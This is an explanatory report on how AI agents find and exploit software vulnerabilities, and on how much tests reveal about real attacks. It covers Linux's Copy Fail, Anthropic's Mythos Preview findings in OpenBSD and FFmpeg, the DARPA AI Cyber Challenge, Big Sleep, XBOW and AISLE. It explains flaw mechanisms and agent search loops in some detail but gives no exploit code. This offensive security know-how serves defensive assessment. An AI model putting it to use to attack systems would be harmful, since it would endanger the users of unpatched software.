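# AI in zero-day discovery, reverse engineering and side-channel attacks: what tests show and what happens in practice

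## The three abilities, and what separates a test from practice

Some computer security specialists look for mistakes in software that an intruder could use. Others work out what a program does when its maker keeps the source code secret, or recover secret keys from a device's timing or power use. AI systems now do a growing part of all three jobs. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests, many of them run by the companies that build the systems, and it is unclear how much the results reveal about real attacks. The question became pressing in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. In *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Jiwon Lim judged that the gap between what a laboratory can achieve and what attackers deploy "remains significant,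 for now".

### From a mistake in code to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone break a written or unwritten security policy, according to *Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of security flaws. Most bugs, such as a misaligned button, do not let anyone do this. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to do something forbidden, such as running the attacker's code.

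The history of one flaw, Copy Fail, shows the full path from mistake to fix. The flaw was in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program can access. Juno Im's *Copy Fail* (2026) traces it to a series of separate changes. In 2011 developers added a cryptographic routine that used its caller's output memory as scratch space. This did no harm at the time because only other kernel code called the routine. In 2015 a new interface gave ordinary programs access to the kernel's cryptography, but it kept input and output in separate memory. In 2017 an optimisation merged the two. The routine could then write scratch data into the kernel's in-memory copy of a file that a user was allowed to read but not change, which let any local user take full control of the machine. Each change was reasonable on its own, and the flaw they created together went unnoticed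 for nearly a decade.

A person and an AI tool found Copy Fail together. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, realised that ordinary programs could pass the kernel's cached copies of files into its cryptographic code. Lee put that observation into a three-sentence prompt for Xint Code, Theori's scanning tool. The scan took about an hour, and Copy Fail was its most severe finding.

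CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides what follows a discovery into reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Theori reported Copy Fail to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. Developers proposed patches two days later and added the fix to the main version of the kernel on 1 April. The flaw received a record in CVE, the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, on 22 April, and Theori published the details on 29 April.

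The last phase, deployment, falls to whoever runs the affected machines, and it went less smoothly. On the day of disclosure, Sam James, a developer of the Gentoo version of Linux, pointed out in *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) that kernel lines older than 6.18 still had no fix. Red Hat's and SUSE's distributions, two of the four on which Theori had demonstrated the attack, ran the older 6.12 line. According to *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, a guide to the flaw by the security company Tenable, some major distributions had not yet shipped updates. Once an update was available, administrators still had to install it and restart their systems, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised in *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026). Meanwhile, a working exploit was public within 24 hours of disclosure, and UCLA's notice to its staff, *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*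 (2026), mentioned reports of attacks by 30 April. On 1 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of vulnerabilities with reliable evidence of attack.

Until the report of 23 March, Copy Fail was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes an announcement that likewise uses the term for flaws "unknown to the maintainers at time of disclosure". After 29 April Copy Fail was an n-day, a vulnerability that is public and patched but still open wherever nobody has installed the update. Neither term fits the four weeks before that date well, because the fix was already in the kernel's public code, and anyone can compare a program before and after a patch to see what changed. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s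 cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of its model, call a patch "a roadmap to the bug" and attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to n-days.

People who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, which gives the maintainer a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix it before they publish. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, observe that this practice assumes discovery is rare, so nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. They cite one estimate, from before AI was used to find flaws, that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. In October 2026, however, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the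 disclosure period was due to end. One such case does not establish a new rate, but easier discovery should make them more common.

### What the attacker starts with

The search for zero-days is easiest to picture when the attacker has the program's source code, the text that programmers write, including function names and comments on what each function does. Open-source projects publish this code. An AI system can read the code, guess where a check is missing, and run the program to test the guess.

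Makers of closed-source software ship only a binary, the machine code that a processor runs. Compiling a program into machine code discards the comments and, if the maker strips the binary, most function and variable names. Reverse engineering means reconstructing what such a program does. The standard tool is the decompiler, which turns machine code back into approximate source code. Defenders use the same methods to study malicious software.

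A side-channel attack can begin with only measurements of a running system. A chip may take slightly longer, or draw slightly more power, for some calculations than for others. If the difference depends on a secret key, an attacker who records enough traces (recordings of the signal while the target works) may be able to calculate the key, even though every answer the chip gives is correct.

In practice the three abilities overlap. Finding a flaw in a closed-source program requires understanding the binary first, and Carlini and colleagues combined the two tasks. They had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from a stripped binary, then gave it both versions and asked it to find vulnerabilities in the reconstruction and check them against the original.

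A timing leak can also be a zero-day, and it can be found by reading source code. In August 2025 the AI system of the security company AISLE flagged one in OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. According to AISLE (2025), one step in computing a certain type of digital signature took a varying amount of time on 64-bit ARM processors, and the leak had been there for about two years. OpenSSL's developers replaced the step with one that always takes the same time. Nobody had shown an attack that used the leak to steal a key. According to the developers' catalogue entry, reproduced in AISLE's *CVE-2025-9231* (2025), the reporter measured a timing signal but did not attempt to recover a key over a network, and OpenSSL does not directly support this type of key in the protocol behind secure websites.

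### Agents, checking tools and scores

An agent is a language model that plans a task, runs tools and reacts to the results over many steps. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model, which supplies the tools, prompts, targets and checks. The same model can do much better or worse in a different scaffold, so a test result reflects the combination of model and scaffold.

Fuzzing, which is older than language models, runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. It works well with a sanitizer, a tool that detects illegal memory use as the program runs. An AI agent can use the same tool to confirm many of the bugs it suspects. Logic flaws are harder to confirm. If a login page admits someone without a password, a sanitizer won't detect the error because the program has done nothing illegal with memory. Recognizing the error requires knowing what a login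 page is for.

A mitigation is a general defence that makes vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them. Linux, for instance, places the kernel's code and data at random positions in memory. An attacker who can write to that memory does not know what is stored where, and typically needs a second vulnerability that reveals the layout.

Precision is the share of a system's reports that are real flaws, and recall is the share of existing flaws that the system finds. If a system reports 50 flaws in a program that contains 300, and 45 of the reports are real, its precision is 90% and its recall is 15%. Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, so Lbath and colleagues rate systems by precision, which a maintainer or reviewer can measure by checking every report. High precision spares maintainers wasted work, but it doesn't mean that a program is safe after a scan.

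### What a test can fix in advance

In a controlled demonstration, the testers choose some of the conditions that an attacker would have to accept as they are. A test on real software can still be a controlled demonstration. Carlini and colleagues, for example, searched for zero-days in real programs but set many of the conditions beforehand.

| Condition | What testers can decide | The choice in Carlini and colleagues' search |
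|---|---|---|
| Target | The program, its version and its settings | Mainly well-audited open-source projects, such as the operating system OpenBSD |
| Materials | Source code, lists of known flaws, debugging tools | Source code and a running copy of the program |
| Hints | A suspect file, a type of flaw, an expert's observation | A short request to find a vulnerability, with a different file for each agent |
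| Automatic check | A signal that tells the agent it has succeeded | A sanitizer for memory flaws, with no equivalent for logic flaws |
| Budget | The number of attempts, the time and the money | About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, for under $20,000 |
| Defenders | Whether anyone watches and responds | None, inside a container cut off from other systems |
| Confirmation | Who decides that a result is real | Outside contractors, before reports went to maintainers |

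Small changes in these conditions can alter a headline result. The single run that found the most serious OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know beforehand which run would succeed. The price of the whole search is a better guide to what an attacker would pay. The one-hour scan time for finding Copy Fail likewise excludes the earlier research that gave Lee the decisive hint. In a separate test on the Firefox browser, the Anthropic team used a stand-in for part of the browser without its sandbox, the barrier that confines a hijacked web page. An exploit that works there has overcome only some of the obstacles it would face on a user's computer.

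Confirmation is especially important because outsiders often cannot see the flaw. Lbath and colleagues grade evidence by whether it rests on the developer's report alone, comes with details that others can check, or has been confirmed independently. Anthropic could not publish most of its findings before maintainers had fixed the flaws, so it published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the files. Once a file is published, its fingerprint will prove that the company held it in April 2026, but until then the fingerprint is not evidence of what the file contains.

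### Five links between a demonstration and harm

For a demonstrated ability to hurt anyone, five things have to hold.

1. The finding is real and new. A false report harms nobody except the maintainer who has to read it. A known flaw tests less than it seems to, because the model may have read the solution in training. Carlini and colleagues noticed Mythos Preview referring to published walkthroughs in a few cases when they asked it to exploit known Linux flaws.

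2. The tested target resembles targets that matter. Organisers of competitions sometimes plant flaws in a program, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that survived years of review. For side channels the resemblance has to include the measuring conditions, since a probe on a bare chip in a laboratory picks up a cleaner signal than an attacker across a network.

3. The flaw can be exploited with normal defences on. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in software that keeps the customers of a cloud provider apart, for example, and could not turn it into a working exploit.

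4. Attackers can obtain and afford the system. Lbath and colleagues distinguish systems that only their builder can use, systems for selected partners, systems that anyone can sign up for, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A provider can close a customer's account, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

5. They act before the fix is installed. They often have time. Verizon found, as the news outlet CyberScoop reported, that more than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix was 43 days. Copy Fail entered that catalogue two days after its disclosure.

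A single flaw has to pass all five links to become a usable attack, but volume helps the attacker. If one finding in a hundred passed, a system that produced three thousand findings would still supply thirty usable attacks. N-days leave fewer links to pass, because the vendor's patch has already established that the flaw is real and an attacker only has to work backwards from the patch.

Defenders need only the first two links and a working fix. They can repair a flaw that nobody has managed to exploit, and they can use a system that no attacker can obtain. But a fix may be incomplete, as were about 7% of the 4,080 security fixes in a study cited by Lbath and colleagues. An exploit can still help defenders decide what to repair first. Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed one memory flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, as unexploitable after reading the source code, because a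 standard mitigation should have blocked it. Mythos Preview's working exploit showed that the mitigation did not cover that code.

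## How AI agents find unknown flaws in source code

An AI agent that searches source code for zero-days follows a loop familiar to human code auditors. It guesses what might be wrong, tests the guess on the running program, and then either drops the guess or writes it up. Carlini and colleagues describe the version they used with Mythos Preview, the same simple scaffold they had used with earlier models.

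### The discovery loop

A large project can have thousands of source files, and little could go wrong in many of them, so the team first asked the model to rate each file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while a file that parses raw data from the internet or decides who may log in can get a 5. The team then started agents on the highest-rated files and worked down the list. Each agent had a different file so that hundreds of them would not all report the same bug.

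An agent reads its assigned file and forms a hypothesis about a bug, for instance that the program copies data using a length supplied by an attacker without checking it. The agent writes an input that should trigger the fault and runs the program. If the fault doesn't occur, it can attach a debugger or add code that prints intermediate values, then revise the hypothesis and try again. At the end, it either states that it found no bug or reports one with an input that reproduces it.

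The test on the running program works best for memory flaws. Most operating systems and browsers are written in C or C++, where programmers manage memory by hand and can easily write past the end of a buffer. Such a write is an error in any program, so a sanitizer can detect it without a description of what the program should do. Carlini and colleagues report that they sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and that all of them were real.

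Finally, a fresh agent reads the report and judges whether it is "real and interesting". For a memory flaw, the sanitizer has already confirmed that the bug is real. The agent mainly removes bugs that are technically valid but affect almost nobody.

The loop has no such test for logic flaws, like a login page that admits someone without a password. The rule that the program broke may be in a protocol standard or the documentation, or only a maintainer may know it. The reviewing agent can judge the report, but it may miss the same errors as the agent that wrote it.

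Engineers can partly get around this by building a separate check for each type of flaw. *The Road to Top 1*, published by XBOW, a company that sells automated break-in tests, describes one such check. When XBOW's system suspects that a website will run a script planted by an outsider, an automated browser visits the page and records whether the script ran. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, prefers fixed tests like this one and told an audience that there are "lots of good reasons not to trust language models" on whether a vulnerability exists. However, some of XBOW's checks do use a language model, according to *The Road to Top 1*.

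These checks cover only the types of flaw that someone anticipated. Anthropic searched mainly for memory flaws, partly because they were easy to verify, so the large number of flaws it found is weak evidence of how well the same models find logic flaws.

### A sixteen-year-old flaw in FFmpeg

Nearly every major service that handles video uses the FFmpeg library to decode it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format, caused by a mismatch between two sizes of number.

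H.264 divides each frame into slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. To smooth the edges between blocks, the decoder sometimes needs pixels from a neighbouring block, but only if that block belongs to the same slice. The decoder therefore keeps a table of the slice number for each block position.

Each entry in that table has 16 bits, so it can hold values from 0 to 65,535. The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits, and the code sets no upper limit on it. The programmers filled the table with −1 to mark positions that no slice owned yet. This sets all 16 bits of each entry to 1, which is 65,535 when read as a slice number, so the same value meant both "empty" and "slice 65,535".

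Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, far below the limit, but an attacker can make a frame with 65,536. Slices are numbered from 0, so the last one is number 65,535. When the decoder reaches a block of that slice at the edge of the frame, it compares the slice's number with the "empty" entry next to it, which is also 65,535. The decoder then treats a block that does not exist as a real neighbour, writes outside its buffer and crashes.

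The "empty" value dates from 2003, when FFmpeg gained its H.264 decoder, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Fuzzers and human reviewers missed it for the next sixteen years, although FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Fuzzers probably missed it because many of them alter sample files at random and keep the altered files that reach new parts of the code. Every ordinary H.264 video already runs the faulty comparison, and a frame with 60,000 slices runs the same lines as a frame with four, so the fuzzer gets no signal that it is getting closer. Random changes are also far more likely to ruin a video than to give it tens of thousands of valid slices. An agent that reads the code can notice the two number sizes and calculate how many slices would make the values collide.

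Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical. It lets an attacker write only a few bytes outside the buffer, which they believe would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The flaw is real, new and in important software, but it probably fails the third of the five links, exploitation with normal defences on. The team found it and several other FFmpeg flaws in several hundred runs that cost roughly $10,000 in total.

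### Many attempts at a low success rate

Searches take hundreds of runs because a single run usually fails. If each run finds a certain flaw with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that all of k runs miss it is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 1%, a hundred runs give a 63% chance of success, and about 300 give 95%.

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) measured p for one flaw. Heelan had recently found it by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program releases memory and later uses it as if the old data were still there. Heelan gave the relevant code to o3, a model from OpenAI, in 100 separate runs. In the prompt, Heelan briefly described ksmbd and told the model to look for use-after-free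 flaws and to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. The model had no tools and could not run the code.

The first test supplied about 3,300 lines of code, enough to follow one command from its arrival to the flaw. The second supplied about 12,000 lines, the code for all the commands. Heelan also ran the first test on two Claude models. The last column applies the formula to the measured rates.

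| Model | Lines of code supplied | Runs that found the flaw, out of 100 | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3,300 | 8 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,300 | 3 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3,300 | 0 | Unknown |
| o3 | 12,000 | 1 | 299 |

When o3 was given nearly four times as much code, its success rate fell from 8% to 1%. The lower rate is uncertain because it is based on one success in 100 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.03% to 5%.

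False alarms were a bigger problem than misses. In the 100 runs of the smaller test, o3 found the bug eight times, reported no bug 66 times and produced 28 false reports. (These add up to 102, perhaps because a run can contain more than one report.) That is 3.5 false reports for every correct one, with no label to tell them apart. In the larger test, Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

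In a reply to a reader, Heelan compared the method to fuzzing because both draw samples from a distribution. If something can check each answer automatically, it does not matter if 99% of the answers are nonsense. In Anthropic's loop, the sanitizer does this checking. For memory flaws, a low chance of success per run therefore only means more computing time, but for logic flaws a person may also have to review the output of each extra run.

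The formula also assumes that p is above zero. If a model never makes the connection needed to find a flaw, even a thousand runs will fail. And nobody knows p for an undiscovered flaw. After 300 failed runs, a searcher can conclude only that any remaining flaw would probably be found in fewer than one run in a hundred.

Heelan's main result is a rediscovery, in which the model has to find a flaw the tester already knows. This lets the tester count hits, misses and false alarms, and compare models on equal terms. If a flaw has long been public, the model may reproduce the answer from its training data, but that is unlikely for one Heelan had only just found. A rediscovery also does not show that the system would have found the flaw without help. In the smaller test, for example, Heelan chose how much surrounding code to include by working out how much this flaw required.

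The larger test also produced a zero-day, a flaw new to Heelan that he found in the output of another run. When a user logs off on one connection, the kernel releases the user's record even though a second connection may still be using it. This flaw was closely related to the known one and of the type the prompt had asked for, so the search was narrower than a request to find anything wrong. Reading the report, Heelan realised that his own proposed fix for the first flaw was incomplete for the same reason. Some of o3's earlier reports had made the same mistake, and others had avoided it.

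### What planted flaws can measure

Testers who plant flaws in a program can measure what share of them an AI system finds. The largest test of this kind was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source projects in which the organisers had hidden 63 flaws. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers accepted a find only if the system supplied an input that triggered the flaw.

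According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws, or 86%, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. A flaw counted toward the 86% if any of the systems found it. The average cost was about $152 per task.

Much of that success did not require a language model. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later found 34 of the same 63 flaws by ordinary fuzzing, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours on each relevant entry point. Their task was easier than the competitors' because they already knew which entry points led to flaws. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C code but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow elaborate formats. The organisers had deliberately made some of the C flaws easy to find, to test how well the systems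 repaired them.

The clearest evidence that language models help is the 22 flaws that the teams' systems found and the fuzzing missed. Many of them required an input that random changes would almost never produce, such as a valid spreadsheet or text that becomes dangerous only after the program decodes it. However, 15 of the 22 were in tasks that gave the system a recent change to the code and told it to look there. A developer reviewing a new change has the same hint, but an attacker searching millions of lines of old code does not.

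Some systems failed because of engineering problems unrelated to understanding code. The network analyser Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably disabled two of the leading systems. One flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once discarded correct answers. Software that grouped similar crashes treated five separate flaws in a single function as one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied standard techniques and did nothing else would have finished in the top three. The final ranking therefore measures engineering at least as much as skill at finding flaws.

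DARPA also counted 43 flaws as patched. Patches, like logic flaws, are hard to check automatically, because no sanitizer can confirm that a repaired program still does what its users want. Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents patch the planted flaws, a general-purpose coding agent and a minimal agent built only for patching. Experts then read every patch that had passed all the automatic tests and found that between 38% and 46% were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Among patches from the two highest-scoring teams in the competition, between 16% and 21% were wrong.

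High recall on planted flaws does not necessarily carry over to real ones. The organisers wrote most of the 63 planted flaws by hand, modelling them on old vulnerabilities, so that no AI system could have seen them in training. But unlike the flaw in FFmpeg, planted flaws have not survived years of fuzzing and review. Lbath and colleagues therefore count results on them only as benchmark evidence.

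The host projects were real, however, and the systems also found flaws nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in 10 projects. After the final, DARPA paid the teams to continue on other important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 more vulnerabilities, according to the news outlet Cybersecurity Dive.

### Zero-days, and who confirms them

A zero-day is the best proof that an AI system can find something other people have missed, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had described. But without a list of all the flaws in the code, nobody can calculate recall (the share of those flaws that the system found), and an outside party has to confirm that each find is real.

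In October 2024, an AI agent called Big Sleep found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. It was one of the first such finds, and the agent had considerable human help. Google's security researchers and its AI laboratory DeepMind had built Big Sleep on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to Google Project Zero (2024), the team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones by hand, and gave the agent one change at a time, asking whether similar problems remained elsewhere. The agent could browse the code and run the program in a debugger.

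Big Sleep found a memory flaw in SQLite that resembles the one in FFmpeg. SQLite uses −1 as a special value in a field that normally holds a column number. One function treated the −1 as an ordinary number and wrote to memory before the start of a buffer. The SQLite developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before the faulty code had appeared in an official release, so ordinary users were not exposed.

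Google's team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing and failed after 150 hours of processor time. They did not take this as proof that Big Sleep was better, because the public service that fuzzes SQLite did not include the affected component and the fuzzer they tried was poorly suited to database queries. They thought a fuzzer built specially for SQLite would probably have done at least as well.

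By mid-2025, agents needed less preparation. According to Lbath and colleagues, the first systems that could find and confirm real vulnerabilities without human intervention appeared around June of that year. Their main example is XBOW, whose system tested live websites without access to their source code. It submitted nearly 1,060 reports through HackerOne, a platform on which organisations invite outsiders to look for flaws, and reached first place in the US ranking. XBOW staff reviewed each report before sending it, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. The organisations, which had no reason to favour XBOW, then judged the reports.

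Lbath and colleagues calculate that these organisations judged 72% of 886 closed reports to be genuine. XBOW's own counts show what that figure includes:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Accepted as real, but not yet resolved | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative only | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| Total | 886 |

The first three rows add up to 641, or 72% of the total. A duplicate is some evidence of the system's skill, because it suggests that the system recognised a real flaw, but the organisation already knew about that flaw. Without the duplicates, 433 reports (49%) were both real and new, which is the first step from a demonstration to harm. That count may be slightly too strict, because XBOW says that many of the "informative" reports described types of flaw that an organisation had chosen to exclude.

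OpenSSL's security release of 27 January 2026 fixed twelve vulnerabilities, and AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* credits the company's AI system with finding all of them. OpenSSL's chief technology officer, Tomas Mraz, confirmed in a statement quoted by AISLE that the company had disclosed all twelve. OpenSSL's developers decided which reports counted as vulnerabilities, and they rated one of the twelve as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. The most serious was a memory flaw that an attacker could trigger before the software had checked any cryptographic key. Three of the twelve dated from 1998 to 2000.

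At least one of the twelve flaws was not a memory flaw. In one encryption mode, OpenSSL could leave the last few bytes of a message unencrypted. This error may not cause a crash, so finding it requires knowing what encryption is supposed to do. The result shows that an AI system can find flaws that a sanitizer would miss, if someone competent judges the reports. AISLE's staff chose the targets, supervised the system and reviewed reports to important projects by hand, though they say the manual review rarely changed anything.

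AISLE found all twelve of the flaws fixed in one OpenSSL release, but its recall is unknown because, as the company acknowledges, nobody knows how many flaws OpenSSL still contains. Its precision is also unknown because the company does not state how many of its reports OpenSSL rejected. A person independently reported one of the twelve flaws 33 days after AISLE did, which provides a small comparison with human researchers.

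A week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced that the model had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. The model had the latest versions of the programs, ordinary tools such as debuggers and fuzzers, and no special instructions on how to use them. The team looked for memory flaws, had the model remove duplicates and rank the crashes, then checked each finding by hand. Outside security researchers helped with the checking as the number of findings grew.

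Flaws that maintainers had already patched show how the model worked. In GhostScript, which processes PDF files, neither fuzzing nor reading the code turned up a flaw. The model then searched the project's history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that needed the same fix but had not received it. Google's engineers had set up this kind of search for Big Sleep by hand sixteen months earlier. In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, the model searched for a function known to be risky and found a place where the program joined pieces of text without checking that the result would fit. Fuzzers had rarely reached that line because many conditions had to hold first.

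The third flaw was in CGIF, a library for GIF images, whose code relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original. GIF compression builds a dictionary of repeated patterns and inserts an extra code to reset it when it is full. With certain images, these extra codes make the output larger than the input, so it overflows its buffer. A fuzzer could run every line of CGIF and still miss the flaw, because it appears only after a particular sequence of steps.

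The total of 500 rests on weaker evidence than these three examples. Anthropic and its contractors checked the flaws and decided which were high severity, and maintainers had patched only some of them when the company published the figure. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, provides an outside assessment for one program. It reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and that Mozilla, which develops the browser, rated 14 of them as high severity. Comparing those 22 vulnerabilities with the 112 confirmed Firefox bugs suggests that most sanitizer-confirmed bugs are real errors but not vulnerabilities.

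Opus 4.6 also found flaws in the Linux kernel. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026), a report on a talk by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, describes a short script that had the model examine the kernel's source code one file at a time. One of the flaws dated from 2003, when a programmer set aside 112 bytes for storing replies from the kernel's file-sharing server. That was enough for the replies the server stored at the time, but a type added later could be 1,056 bytes long. When Carlini repeated the search with two older Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found only a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 had found.

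By then, checking candidate flaws took longer than finding them. Carlini had several hundred more kernel crashes that he had not reported, because he had not had time to check whether they were real vulnerabilities and did not want to send the maintainers unchecked reports.

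## Flaws found by restricted models, and whether others could find them

On 7 April 2026, two months after the Opus 4.6 results, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected companies and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Withholding the model's ability to find flaws protects people only if outsiders cannot find the same flaws with the models they already have.

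### What Anthropic reported in April

Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities within a few weeks. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the model's findings, so the team could describe only a handful. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

The flaw is in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol that numbers the data sent over the internet so that the sender can resend whatever gets lost. A receiver can report which ranges of data have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. After each report, OpenBSD deletes the gaps that have been filled and adds any new gap to the end of the list. If one report made OpenBSD delete the only gap on the list and also add a new one, OpenBSD would try to attach the new entry to the one it had just deleted, and the machine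 would crash.

Two small mistakes make this possible, even though the reported range would have to start both below the old gap and above everything acknowledged so far. First, OpenBSD checked the end of the range but not the start, so an attacker could set the start to any number. Second, because TCP's numbers eventually wrap around to zero, OpenBSD compared two of them by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign. That works for numbers that are close together, as real ones always are. If they are far enough apart, the sign comes out wrong, and one number can count as both lower than the gap and higher than everything acknowledged. An attacker could use this to crash an OpenBSD machine remotely and repeatedly, though Carlini and colleagues describe no effect beyond a crash.

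The run that found the OpenBSD TCP flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost under $20,000. The TCP flaw was the most serious of several dozen findings from that search, which works out at a few hundred dollars per finding. The full $20,000 is only a rough estimate of what it costs to find one serious OpenBSD flaw, because it rests on a single success and leaves out the wages of the people who checked the results.

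The team could not describe thousands of its findings, so it relied on a sample. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports, agreeing with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and coming within one level of it in 98%. From this, Carlini and colleagues projected more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones. The projection depends on the 198 resembling the unreviewed reports, but Anthropic was sending its contractors the most severe findings first.

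Anthropic published fingerprints of fifteen files and promised to release each file within 135 days of reporting the corresponding flaw. As of 17 July 2026, before that period had ended, it had released none of them. At least one of the flaws may have become public by another route. Anthropic's (2026) list of disclosed flaws now includes one in Firecracker, a program that keeps cloud customers apart. It resembles the unnamed flaw in this kind of program, which Mythos Preview could not exploit, but only the fingerprinted file could confirm that the two are the same.

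### How many of the findings were real

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports a much larger check. By then Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and of high or critical severity.

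This sample included only findings from the group that the model rated most serious, so the 90.6% does not cover the 16,817 findings that it rated medium or low. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings in the most serious group and projected nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. That projection is right only if the same share of the 4,450 unassessed findings are high or critical.

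Precision stayed high as the firms reviewed more findings. By 2 November they had assessed 6,376 findings of all severities and confirmed 94.2% of them, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard. These include findings from other Claude models, so the figures do not measure Mythos Preview alone. The full list of candidates had grown to 37,966.

However, a real flaw is not necessarily new. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates as true positives, along with flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Garrity's analysis for the security-data company VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity also doubted the high precision, because Anthropic had withdrawn more entries from its public ledger (245) than maintainers had fixed (202). This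 is weak evidence of false reports, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry if the issue was already known, or if it edits the details and enters them again.

The severity ratings are less reliable than the findings. In May, the firms downgraded to medium or low 31% of the findings they had judged real. Yet in November, Anthropic again reported 88% exact agreement between its models and the firms, this time on 1,868 findings. Of the findings that the models had rated high or critical, the firms kept 96% in those two categories. The difference probably arises because the November comparison covers only findings in the disclosure ledger. Anthropic gives priority to disclosing serious flaws, so findings that a firm had downgraded were less likely to be included.

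Even in that favourable sample, the firms agreed with only 170 of 302 "critical" ratings, or 56%. The overall agreement figure is higher because it includes many "high" ratings, with which the firms nearly always agreed. Maintainers were stricter still. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers know which parts of their software an outsider can reach, so their ratings are probably the better guide to danger, although they may have reasons to play down flaws in their own work.

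The ledger strengthens the evidence on logic flaws, which was limited when Anthropic was searching mainly for memory errors. Its public entries include two flaws that a sanitizer would not have detected. One let attackers forge certificates that the encryption library wolfSSL would accept, and the other let an outsider become an administrator of the chat server Rocket.Chat without logging in.

### Judging a piece of code and searching a whole project

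AISLE, whose system had found the twelve OpenSSL flaws released in January, argued that discoveries like these did not require a restricted model. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap open-weight models "recovered much of the same analysis" when given the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The blog flyingpenguin, which is highly critical of Anthropic, reported in its *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) that all eight open-weight models AISLE tried detected the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found and exploited.

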